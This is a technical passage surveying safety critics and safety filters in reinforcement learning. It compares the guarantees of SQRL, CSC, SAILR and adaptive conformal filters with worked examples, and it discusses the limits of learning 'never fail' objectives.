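But the critic is learned during the practice phase, and the policy keeps changing afterwards. Suppose a robot walks laps around a warehouse, and on each lap it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut. With probability 0.2 the shortcut leads onto an oily patch, where every action makes the robot fall with probability 0.3. Without discounting, the risk of a fall from one shortcut is 0.06, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 allows it. This environment satisfies assumptions 2 and 4, and enough practice would satisfy assumption 3.

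If the robot always took the detour by the end of its practice, an exact critic for that policy assigns every shortcut a fall probability of 0.06. The mask then allows a new policy to take the shortcut on ten laps, and that policy falls with probability $1 - 0.94^{10} = 0.46$. The δ-shield has the same weakness because it also evaluates each action as if the agent will behave well afterwards.

Retraining the critic for every new policy does not always help, because there may be no critic whose ratings are exact for the behaviour they produce. Suppose a policy takes the shortcut on every lap where the mask permits it, and the laps never end. If the mask permits the shortcut, the robot will certainly fall eventually, so the exact rating is 1 and the mask should block the shortcut. But if the mask blocks it, the robot takes detours forever, so the exact rating of a single shortcut is 0.06 and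 the mask should permit it.

The oily patch also shows a gap in assumption 4. Every action there may leave the robot standing, as the assumption requires, but each has a risk of at least 0.3, so the mask removes them all. The proof needs an action whose risk is below the threshold, which assumption 4 does not guarantee. In the implementation, the agent samples several actions and, if none passes the mask, takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

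The published proof of the theorem argues by contradiction. If a masked policy's risk reached $\epsilon$, the policy would at some point take an action that can lead directly to failure. By assumption 2, that action fails with probability above $\epsilon$, so the mask would have removed it. Discounting breaks this argument because the critic multiplies the probability by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an action that fails immediately with probability 0.12 is rated 0.084 and permitted. Raising the minimum in assumption 2 to $\epsilon/\gamma$ fixes this but changes the theorem. No permitted action can then fail immediately, so an agent that always has a permitted action never fails. The assumption now excludes the small risks that a threshold above zero is meant to allow.

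The paper's defaults are a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. With these values, an action that leads to a certain fall in seven steps gets a rating of $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$ and passes. The rating on the endless ledge, with its 1% risk per step, would be 0.02. Episodes in the paper's walking task last up to 500 steps.

The experiments depart from the assumptions in other ways too. In one task, the friction under a robot's feet rises by 25% after practice, so a critic that was exact before the change may not be exact after it. Assumption 3 covers new states and actions but not new dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues also drew the next action from the unmasked policy when training the critic, because the early critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. As a result, the trained critic estimates a different quantity from the one in the theorem.

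SQRL was tested in three simulations. An agent that had to reach a goal past two lava pits fell into one about 1% of the time while learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it walked around the pits, and with 0.2 it crossed the narrow bridge between them. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 m/s fell around 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, about a third as often as one without a safety critic. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with SQRL than with any other method tested, although the agent without a critic became better at the rotation.

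### Comparing two policies step by step

The analyses of CSC and SAILR both use the performance difference lemma to bound how much riskier a policy $\pi$ can be than a policy $\mu$ whose risk is known. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) traces the lemma back to Kakade and Langford in 2002.

Let $V^\mu(s)$ be the discounted failure probability of $\mu$ from state $s$. The advantage

$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$$

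is the extra risk of taking action $a$ once and then following $\mu$, compared with following $\mu$ from the start. The lemma states that the total difference between two policies is the discounted sum of these single-step differences along the path of $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = V^\mu(s_0) + \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

To prove it, let $c(s_t)$ be 1 at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise. On average, $A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$ equals $c(s_t) + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the term $\gamma^{t+1} V^\mu(s_{t+1})$ from step $t$ cancels the term $-\gamma^{t+1} V^\mu(s_{t+1})$ from step $t+1$. This leaves the discounted costs, which add up to $V^\pi(s_0)$, and the term $-V^\mu(s_0)$.

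For the warehouse robot, let $\mu$ be the policy that always takes the detour. Its risk is 0, and every shortcut has an advantage of 0.06. On the patch all actions are equally risky, so their advantage is 0. The robot attempts the second shortcut with probability 0.94, the third with probability $0.94^2$, and so on. Ten shortcuts therefore contribute $0.06\,(1 + 0.94 + \dots + 0.94^9) = 0.46$, the figure found above.

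### Overestimating risk and limiting each update

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, presents a method that requires a signal indicating when the agent has failed, but no practice environment. To guard against a bad critic, the method pushes the critic's estimates of the probability of failure upwards and keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

To push the estimates upwards, training minimises the usual Bellman error plus the term

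$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded } a}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

The method lowers the risk ratings of recorded actions and raises those of actions the current policy would choose. The two changes cancel where the policy acts as it did in the recorded data, so the method adds caution mainly where the policy acts differently.

The filter samples an action from the policy and executes it if its rating is at most $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_{\text{old}})$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ is the share of episodes that failed in the previous round. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest rating. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold is at most 0.0003.

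Each policy update must also keep the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, below a limit $\delta$. The paper's Theorem 1 states that after every update, with probability at least $1-\omega$, the new policy satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

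- $\chi$ is the designer's limit.
- $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and it shrinks as the agent collects more data.
- $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of the advantage. It has a minus sign because the true risk is lower than the estimated risk by this amount at each step.
- The last term pays for a mismatch between states. The performance difference lemma needs the advantages in states that the new policy will visit, but the data come from states that the old policy visited.

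In the last term, $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) collects the inequalities behind this term. The state distributions under the two policies differ by at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the policies' action probabilities, which is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Multiplying $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ and $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ together gives the term in the theorem.

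The term is very large for the discount factors engineers use because its denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$. The table uses $\epsilon_C = 0.01$.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Last term with $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta$ needed to bring the last term down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.00006 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.0000035 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 0.000000005 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 14 gives no information. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cannot compute $\epsilon_C$ before an update and can guarantee only that it is at most 2. With these values, the last term is 2,800. Other methods that limit updates in this way have the same problem. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound with the same factor and notes that it loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless $\delta$ also shrinks.

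In principle, a large enough overestimate $\Delta$ cancels the last term. The paper derives a condition for this using $\epsilon_C \le 2$, and at its own settings the condition requires $\Delta$ to exceed 28. No critic can meet this condition, because its outputs never exceed 1. A smaller $\epsilon_C$ lowers the required $\Delta$, which is about $14\,\epsilon_C$, but the proof also assumes that the new policy's actions pass the filter. That assumption limits their estimated advantage to 0.0003 and therefore limits $\Delta$ to $0.0003 + \epsilon_C$. $\Delta$ can satisfy both requirements only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.00002, which means that the update barely changes the risk in any state.

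The proof also has two less rigorous steps. The filter checks actions that the old policy proposed, but the proof applies the check to actions of the new policy. The paper interprets $V$ as the probability of failing in an episode, which is undiscounted, but the proof relies on an inequality that holds for discounted sums.

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that the overestimate holds only on average. Suppose the critic gives nine harmless actions a risk rating of 0.1 and gives a tenth, whose true risk is 0.5, a rating of 0. It overestimates risk by 0.04 on average, yet a filter with any threshold below 0.1 permits only the dangerous action. Searching for the action with the lowest rating makes such errors more likely to matter, because it favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. The paper also compares trained CSC and SQRL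 critics on a simple system with a known safe set, in which a particle must stay between two walls. The CSC critic underestimated safety, as intended. The SQRL critic largely found the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs. They report up to 50% fewer failures than with earlier methods. There were still quite a few failures when they set $\chi$ to 0, although the failure rate soon dropped and was below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. They give several reasons:

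- The neural network is inaccurate early in training, and the theory does not account precisely for this error.
- The filter stops searching after 100 samples, so the agent sometimes executes an action that did not pass. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training.
- An agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal has to fail a few times.

They also remark that a limit on the probability of failure still allows some failures, but this cannot explain failures when the limit is 0.

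### Acting no worse than a backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare each action with what a backup policy $\mu$ would do. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of the risk of taking action $a$ and then following $\mu$, and let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be its average over the actions of $\mu$. Their method, SAILR, lets $\mu$ take over whenever

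$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta.$$

If the estimate is exact and $\eta = 0$, safety follows directly from the performance difference lemma. The filter executes either an action whose advantage is at most 0 or an action of $\mu$, and the actions of $\mu$ have an average advantage of 0. Every term in the sum is therefore at most 0 on average, so the filtered policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \le V^\mu(s_0).$$

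The right-hand side contains the backup policy's risk only from the starting state, because the later values cancel in the sum. The backup policy may therefore be useless in much of the environment. Suppose it has a risk of 0.01 from the start but always falls at once on an icy ramp. An action that leads to the ramp with probability 0.1 has a rating of almost 0.1, so the filter blocks it wherever the backup policy is much safer than that. This keeps the agent's discounted probability of reaching the ramp at about 0.01 or less. If the agent does reach the ramp, the filter permits every action, because none is worse than the backup policy's. A filter with a fixed threshold would reject every action there, which Wagener and colleagues consider overly conservative, since the agent might find a way off by itself.

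#### When the estimate is not exact

Wagener and colleagues call a filter $\sigma$-admissible if its estimate lies between 0 and $\gamma$ outside the failure set and satisfies, for every action in every non-failure state,

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \;\ge\; c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big].$$

The number $\sigma$ is the most by which the estimate may fall below the discounted estimate for the next step. If $\sigma = 0$, the estimate is never below the backup policy's true risk. The exact risk of any backup policy satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 0$, and $k$ rounds of value iteration reduce $\sigma$ to $\gamma^k \sigma$.

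The cancellation behind the performance difference lemma works for any function of the state, so $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ can take the place of $V^\mu(s)$. Each remaining term is then

$$c(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Q(s',\mu)\big] - \bar Q(s,\mu) \;\le\; \sigma + \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu),$$

which is at most $\sigma + \eta$ on average, because the filter blocks larger differences. The discount weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the safety bound during training:

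$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\le\; \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The published version also caps $\sigma + \eta$ at $2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an estimated backup risk of 0.02, the bound is 0.12 if $\sigma + \eta = 0.001$, but 1.02 if $\sigma + \eta = 0.01$. The proof contains a sharper formula, based on the fact that the agent can add risk only while it has not yet failed:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma + \sigma + \eta}.$$

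This formula gives 0.11 and 0.51 in the two cases and never exceeds 1. One line of the published proof uses the failure probability where it should use the survival probability, but the formula given here is correct. Critic error enters the formula through $\sigma$, and an error of up to $e$ in every rating can raise $\sigma$ by as much as $(1+\gamma)e$.

#### Removing the filter after training

SAILR also has a guarantee for the trained policy without the filter. During training, the learning algorithm sees a modified environment in which a blocked action ends the episode and costs a penalty of 1, while ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent thus learns to avoid the filter's interventions. Suppose the algorithm finds a policy $\hat\pi$ whose return in this environment is within $\kappa$ of the best possible. Then, in the original environment and with no filter,

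$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \kappa \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\hat\pi}(s_0) \le \bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \kappa.$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected reward, and $\pi^*$ is any policy chosen for comparison, such as the best one within the risk limit. $P$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger the filter. Each time the filter stops $\pi^*$, that policy loses at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ in later reward and incurs the penalty of 1. Wagener and colleagues round the sum up to $2/(1-\gamma)$. The highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $P = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. The agent can lose all of this return if the best policy nearly always passes through states that the filter blocks.

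The $\kappa$ in the safety bound is a more serious problem, because the bound adds lost reward to the probability of failure. An algorithm that comes within 1% of the highest possible return has $\kappa = 1$, which makes the safety bound useless. To add no more than 0.01 to the risk, the algorithm would have to come within 0.01% of the highest possible return. A larger penalty $R$ reduces the added risk to $\kappa/R$, but it raises the first term of the reward bound to $(R + 1/(1-\gamma))P$ and makes the modified environment harder to learn in.

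The guarantee without the filter also requires that every state with a blocked action has at least one action that the filter permits. Wagener and colleagues call such a set of blocked actions partial. SAILR meets this requirement automatically when the backup policy uses the same actions as the agent, because the lowest rating of any action is never above the backup policy's average. In their example of a set that isn't partial, an agent can earn a reward of 1 by moving to a state in which the filter blocks the only action. The move is worth $1 - \gamma R$, so the agent learns to make it if the penalty $R$ is below $1/\gamma$. Once the filter is removed, the agent takes that action and fails. As with failure penalties in an ordinary value function, no fixed $R$ is large enough for every environment.

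#### Tests of SAILR

In 2021, Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot rewarded for following a circle wider than its permitted area, and on a simulated half-cheetah that had to keep one part of its body within a height range. SAILR had far fewer safety violations during training than three other methods, which were constrained policy optimisation, a Lagrangian method for constrained MDPs, and the same Lagrangian method with a CSC critic. On the half-cheetah, the difference was several orders of magnitude.

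One version for the half-cheetah used a filter that only predicted the body height one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the filter sometimes left the agent with no permitted action. For the point robot, safety violations kept accumulating during training when the filter simulated its backup policy with half the robot's true mass and counted a cost only for entering the failure set. A cost that rose gradually near that set's boundary made violations much rarer, so the main experiments used one.

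The thresholds in several of these tests were too high for the theorem to explain the results. The point robot with a neural network critic used $\eta = 0.08$, which adds 8 to the simple bound when $\gamma = 0.99$. The half-cheetah with a planning controller used $\eta = 0.2$, which adds 20 at the same $\gamma$. Even the sharper formula gives bounds of at least 0.89 and 0.95 for the two tests.

Recent work has begun to analyse how interventions affect learning. *SafeExplorer* (2026) proves that its estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, is unbiased for the combined behaviour of the agent and any recovery policy. The theorem concerns reward and covers the estimate, but not the full update used in practice. In three simulated walking tasks, the method reduced falls during training by a factor of 21 to about 255 compared with standard PPO and earned at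 least as much reward.

### The three guarantees side by side

| | SQRL | CSC | SAILR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | A practice environment where failure is tolerable, and data from it that cover the new task | A signal that marks failures | A backup policy that is safe from the starting states, and an estimate of its risk |
| Safety during training | Risk below $\epsilon$, if the critic is exact for each new policy | Risk at most $\chi$ plus error terms, which exceed 1 at the paper's settings | Estimated risk of the backup policy plus $(\sigma+\eta)/(1-\gamma)$ |
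| Safety at deployment | The same limit, if the mask stays in place | The same bound, applied to the final policy | The training bound plus $\kappa$, with no filter |
| Type of risk | Discounted failure probability from states where some action passes | Discounted failure probability averaged over starting states, with confidence $1-\omega$ | Discounted failure probability averaged over starting states |

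The three filters treat the warehouse robot's shortcut, which has a risk of 0.06, differently even when all their ratings are accurate. SQRL with a threshold of 0.1 and a critic from the practice phase permits the shortcut on every lap, and nothing in its theorem shows the designer that the risks add up. CSC with a threshold of 0.0003 blocks the shortcut, as does SAILR if the backup policy takes the detour and $\eta$ is 0. With $\eta = 0.06$, SAILR permits the shortcut on every lap, but its simple bound rises to 6, so the designer can see before training that the guarantee is gone.

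## How much safety is left when the critic is inaccurate?

If designers know a limit on the critic's error, they can allow for it by making the filter's threshold stricter. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) prove in *Safe Score Matching* that this works for critics that estimate a margin. However, it is hard to find a limit that holds everywhere the filter uses the critic.

### Tightening the threshold

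Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the correct, undiscounted value for a margin critic, so that an action is safe if $Q^*(s,a) \ge 0$. Suppose the learned critic $Q$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action that the filter checks, and the filter accepts an action only if $Q(s,a) \ge \varepsilon$. Then every accepted action is safe:

1. The error limit gives $Q^*(s,a) \ge Q(s,a) - \varepsilon$.
2. The filter's test gives $Q(s,a) - \varepsilon \ge 0$.
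3. Together they give $Q^*(s,a) \ge 0$.

Li and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics. They also prove the result for states, rating each state by the best of several sampled actions. If the sample misses the best action, the rating is too low, which errs on the side of safety. They also show that if the threshold stays at 0, an unsafe action can pass only if its true value lies between $-\varepsilon$ and 0.

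However, the tightened filter may also block safe actions with true values between 0 and $2\varepsilon$. In the earlier example, a car is 12 m from a wall, is moving at 10 m/s, and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s². The table shows the highest acceleration that the tightened filter allows.

| Error limit $\varepsilon$ | If the critic is exact here | If the critic is too low by $\varepsilon$ here |
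|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 4.77 m/s² | 4.77 m/s² |
| 0.1 m | 4.30 m/s² | 3.83 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 2.41 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m/s² | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

For a critic that estimates a failure probability, the designer subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the permitted risk. When the permitted risk is small, even a small $\varepsilon$ can make the filter block every action. With the threshold of 0.0003 from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, this would happen for any $\varepsilon$ above 0.0003.

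The proposition covers only the actions that pass the filter, and in some safe states there may be none. If the filter then executes the highest-rated action, that action's true value can be up to $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best action. One such step can take the agent from the edge of the safe set into a doomed state. The filter therefore needs a backup policy whose safety does not depend on the same critic.

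The limit $\varepsilon$ must also include the bias from discounting. In the countdown with margins of +1 and −1, the exact discounted critic at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives 0.27 instead of the correct −1 when the failure is 100 steps away, an error of 1.27 before any training error. A threshold of 1.27 would block every action, because no margin exceeds 1.

### What a small training loss leaves open

Training minimises the average error over recorded data, but the proposition requires a limit on the largest error. A mean squared error of 0.0001 can include an error of 1 on one transition in 10,000. Wang and Zhang's theorem about learning safe sets from a log similarly assumes a limit on the error in every state in the current set.

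The loss also measures the wrong quantity. A critic's Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of its equation, and it can be small when the values themselves are far off. Let $B$ be the largest Bellman error and $D$ the largest error in the values. If the update is a contraction with factor $\gamma$, then

$$D \le B + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{B}{1-\gamma}.$$

In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove that for any MDP and any fixed policy, some value function reaches the upper limit on value error, which is the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest Bellman error of 1, the largest value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. The value error can be this large because if a critic is too high by the same amount everywhere, both sides of the Bellman equation are too high by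 nearly the same amount, and the difference between them is small.

A safety critic can have a small Bellman error and still be far from the correct value. Suppose that on the endless ledge, where each step is fatal with probability 0.01, the critic outputs 0 on the ledge and 1 after a fall. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the right-hand side of its Bellman equation is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so the Bellman error on the ledge is about 0.01. The correct discounted value there is about 0.50, so the critic's value error is about fifty times its Bellman error.

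Gaps in the data can hide a critic's error completely. Suppose a log contains cars approaching an icy bend but none braking on it. A critic can assign a risk of 0 to both the approach and the braking and satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition, even if braking there always causes a crash. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that such errors can occur whenever the data lack a state and action that the policy can reach. In their experiments, directly minimising the Bellman error produced the lowest Bellman error but less accurate values than an iterative method, even with a million transitions from the policy under evaluation.

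### A policy that seeks out the errors

Even a low error rate can be misleading, because the agent does not pick its actions at random. Suppose that one in every 1,000 actions that pass the filter is unsafe, and that the task policy compares 100 passing actions and takes the one with the highest reward. If reward has nothing to do with the critic's errors, the chosen action is unsafe with probability 0.001. But dangerous actions often pay well, as shortcuts do. If an unsafe action always pays more than the safe ones, the policy takes one whenever there is one among the 100, which has probability

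$$1 - 0.999^{100} = 0.095.$$

The critic is the same in both cases, but the failure rate per decision is 95 times higher. Over ten such decisions, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 63% instead of 1%. A policy that compared 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of choosing an unsafe one in a single decision, so a better optimiser makes the problem worse.

The calculation treats errors as independent, but a neural network that is wrong about one action tends to be wrong about similar ones. Most states may then contain no errors. However, if a policy finds an error that raises its reward, it can return to that error in every episode until new data correct the critic.

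A related bias arises when an algorithm selects the lowest risk estimate, which tends to be too low. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.1, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the ten estimates is then 0.054 on average. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such underestimates accumulate because they become the training targets for earlier states and actions.

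*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared critics' cost estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for two standard constrained MDP methods, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. The critics consistently underestimated cost during training. The paper's remedy stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead replaces the estimate with an upper confidence bound, which raises the estimated cost where the critic is uncertain. Both remedies add caution where an error is likely to do harm, but neither establishes the limit $\varepsilon$ that a safe threshold needs.

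Some filters become more lenient when the critic is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains several critics and uses a pessimistic average of their predictions. But its filter also relaxes the constraint when the critics disagree, and so corrects the action less. This avoids large corrections based on unreliable estimates, but lets through more actions that the critics rate as unsafe. In simulation, a four-legged robot using this method fell less often than one with a standard learned barrier function. The evidence is purely empirical, and doubling the prediction horizon from 25 to 50 steps tended to reduce performance.

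### Measuring the error after training

A designer can also test a finished critic and set the threshold from the results. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) simulates the critic's own policy from many starting states to find the highest value the critic gives to a state from which this policy fails. A threshold above that value would exclude all the unsafe states. The paper uses a statistical method to bound that highest value with high confidence from a finite sample.

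*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which turns a sample of past errors into a limit for new ones. The designer might ask for 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the states above the threshold are unsafe. The guarantee applies to states drawn at random, so a task policy that steers towards the unsafe states can fail much more often.

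A worst-case limit requires a proof that covers every state. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated solver to bound how far a network is from satisfying the reachability equation anywhere in a chosen region, and derives from this bound a limit on the error of the learned safe set. When the solver finds a point that violates the bound, the method adds it to the training data and tries again. The method needs a model of the system's dynamics because the equation contains them.

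### A threshold that moves with the errors

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the threshold while the agent is running. Their filter, ACoFi, uses a margin critic trained with Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation. At each step it does the following:

1. After an action, it computes the right-hand side of the critic's equation from the new observation and records how far the critic's prediction was too high. If the prediction was too low, it records 0.
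2. It sets an allowance $q$ that covers a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the recorded errors.
3. It accepts the task policy's next action if $Q(s,a) \ge q + \gamma m + (1-\gamma)\,g(s)$, where $m$ is the margin that the designer wants to keep. Otherwise it executes the action that the critic rates safest.

If the critic's next error is at most $q$, an accepted action leads to a state with a learned value of at least $m$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, $m = 0.1$, a current margin of 3 and an error allowance of $q = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.658.

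A miss is an error larger than the allowance. The filter updates $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses and $\lambda$ is a step size. In the car experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05, so each miss lowered $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without one raised it by 0.01. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger allowance and a more cautious filter. If $\alpha_t$ falls too low, the allowance becomes infinite and the backup policy takes over.

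One miss and four steps without a miss cancel out, so the long-run share of misses must be 20%. More precisely, after $T$ steps the share differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.2, this is $17/T$. The share of misses is then at most 21.7% after 1,000 steps, but the bound exceeds 100% for the first 21 steps. The theorem does not limit the risk in any particular state. It also does not rule out a first mistake, because the filter becomes more cautious only after observing errors. For these reasons, Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft.

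The guarantee also applies to the learned value, not to true safety. The filter measures errors by comparing the two sides of the critic's equation, so, like the Bellman error, it can understate how wrong the critic is. If the critic is too high by 1 throughout a region, the recorded error can be as small as 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.98$.

Huriot and colleagues also conclude that at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the task policy's own steps will keep the learned value above $m$. This does not follow, because the theorem counts misses over all steps, including those of the backup policy. If 20% of all steps are misses, and the task policy acts on half the steps and every miss occurs there, then 40% of its own steps are misses.

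The first test of the filter used a simulated car that receives images from above, drives forward and can only steer. The task controller steered toward a goal and ignored two obstacles. In each of 16 runs per condition, the car had to reach the goal five times, which took about 600 steps. The table shows the average number of steps per run at which the learned value was below the required margin of 0.1.

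| Driving conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached every goal under all three methods. ACoFi used the backup policy on 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold.

In the second, harder test, a simulated car had to navigate around fixed and movable obstacles using camera images, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The learned value was negative on 287 steps per run without a filter, on 140 with a fixed threshold and on 36 with ACoFi at $\alpha = 0.2$. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 reduced ACoFi's count to 20. Both filters severely disrupted the task, cutting the number of goals the car reached per run from 5.9 to about 1.2 (for ACoFi, at $\alpha = 0.2$). Both tests used the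 learned critic itself to classify steps as unsafe, so the figures do not show how many collisions the filters prevented.

### How far tests can replace a certificate

Li and colleagues left the threshold at 0 in their own experiments rather than tightening it. They wrote that a limit on the critic's error is hard to establish when the critic learns from changing data. They measured how often their trained policy failed from starting states that its critic had rated safe. On two of three simulated flight tasks, their critic's "safe" ratings were more reliable than those of every other method tested. On the third, where a drone had to follow a circle close to the edge of its permitted area, another method's ratings were more reliable and covered more states.

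FAITH is a safety filter for a humanoid robot. Zhang and colleagues call its critic a practical estimate, not a certificate, because of discounting and the critic network's errors. The filter is also a network, and it learns to correct actions by balancing the size of the change against a penalty for predicted harm, so it could let an unsafe action through even if the critic were exact. In a test with a point mass on a line, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value lowered the safety rate from 100% to 0.01%. FAITH's acceptance test includes a safety margin, but Zhang and colleagues do not derive it from a bound on the critic's error.

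The humanoid's safety rate of 99.95% comes from 4,096 simulated runs, so about two of them failed. If future runs come from the same distribution, the failure rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. These runs used the trained task policy, so the safety rate reflects any failures caused by that policy exploiting the critic's errors. The rate may not hold for a different task policy.

FAITH reduces this problem by sometimes running its backup policy during training, so that the critic also learns about actions the task policy would not choose. Without this step, the point mass's average safety rate fell to 84% and varied widely between training runs. Zhang and colleagues also froze a finished filter and trained a new task policy through it. The safety rate was 99.98% for the point mass and 100% for a simulated car, so the new policies found few errors to exploit. They report no such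 test for the humanoid, whose many possible movements give a new policy far more ways to find errors.

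## What can be guaranteed when the environment's dynamics must be learned?

Suppose an agent must press one of two unmarked buttons, one harmless and one fatal. Before anyone presses a button, the agent observes the same things whichever one is fatal, so any rule for choosing picks the fatal button with probability at least one half in one of the two cases. If the agent may also wait, it can guarantee its safety by waiting forever, but only if waiting is already known to be harmless.

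A simulator or a log of past accidents can supply the missing information. But even an agent that can try everything in a simulator cannot learn to avoid failure forever unless it knows something about the environment in advance.

### Why "never fail" cannot be learned from data alone

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The paper calls a goal learnable if there is an algorithm that, in every finite MDP, draws $N$ sample transitions and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, outputs a policy whose probability of meeting the goal is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. $N$ may depend on the goal, $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

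Their theorem states that a goal is learnable if and only if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run meets the goal. This condition holds for "avoid failure for 100 steps" but not for "never fail".

A small example shows why. In the starting state, one action leads to a safe resting place with probability $p$, the other leads to failure with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which action is which. The chance that $N$ samples reveal anything is at most

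$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With a million samples and $p = 10^{-8}$, the chance that the samples include a failure is 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent can only guess. If it guesses wrong and keeps repeating the action, it will eventually fail with probability one. More samples do not solve this, because for any sample size $N$ there is a $p$ too small to detect. Over 100 steps, however, the wrong action fails with probability at most $10^{-6}$, so a wrong guess hardly matters.

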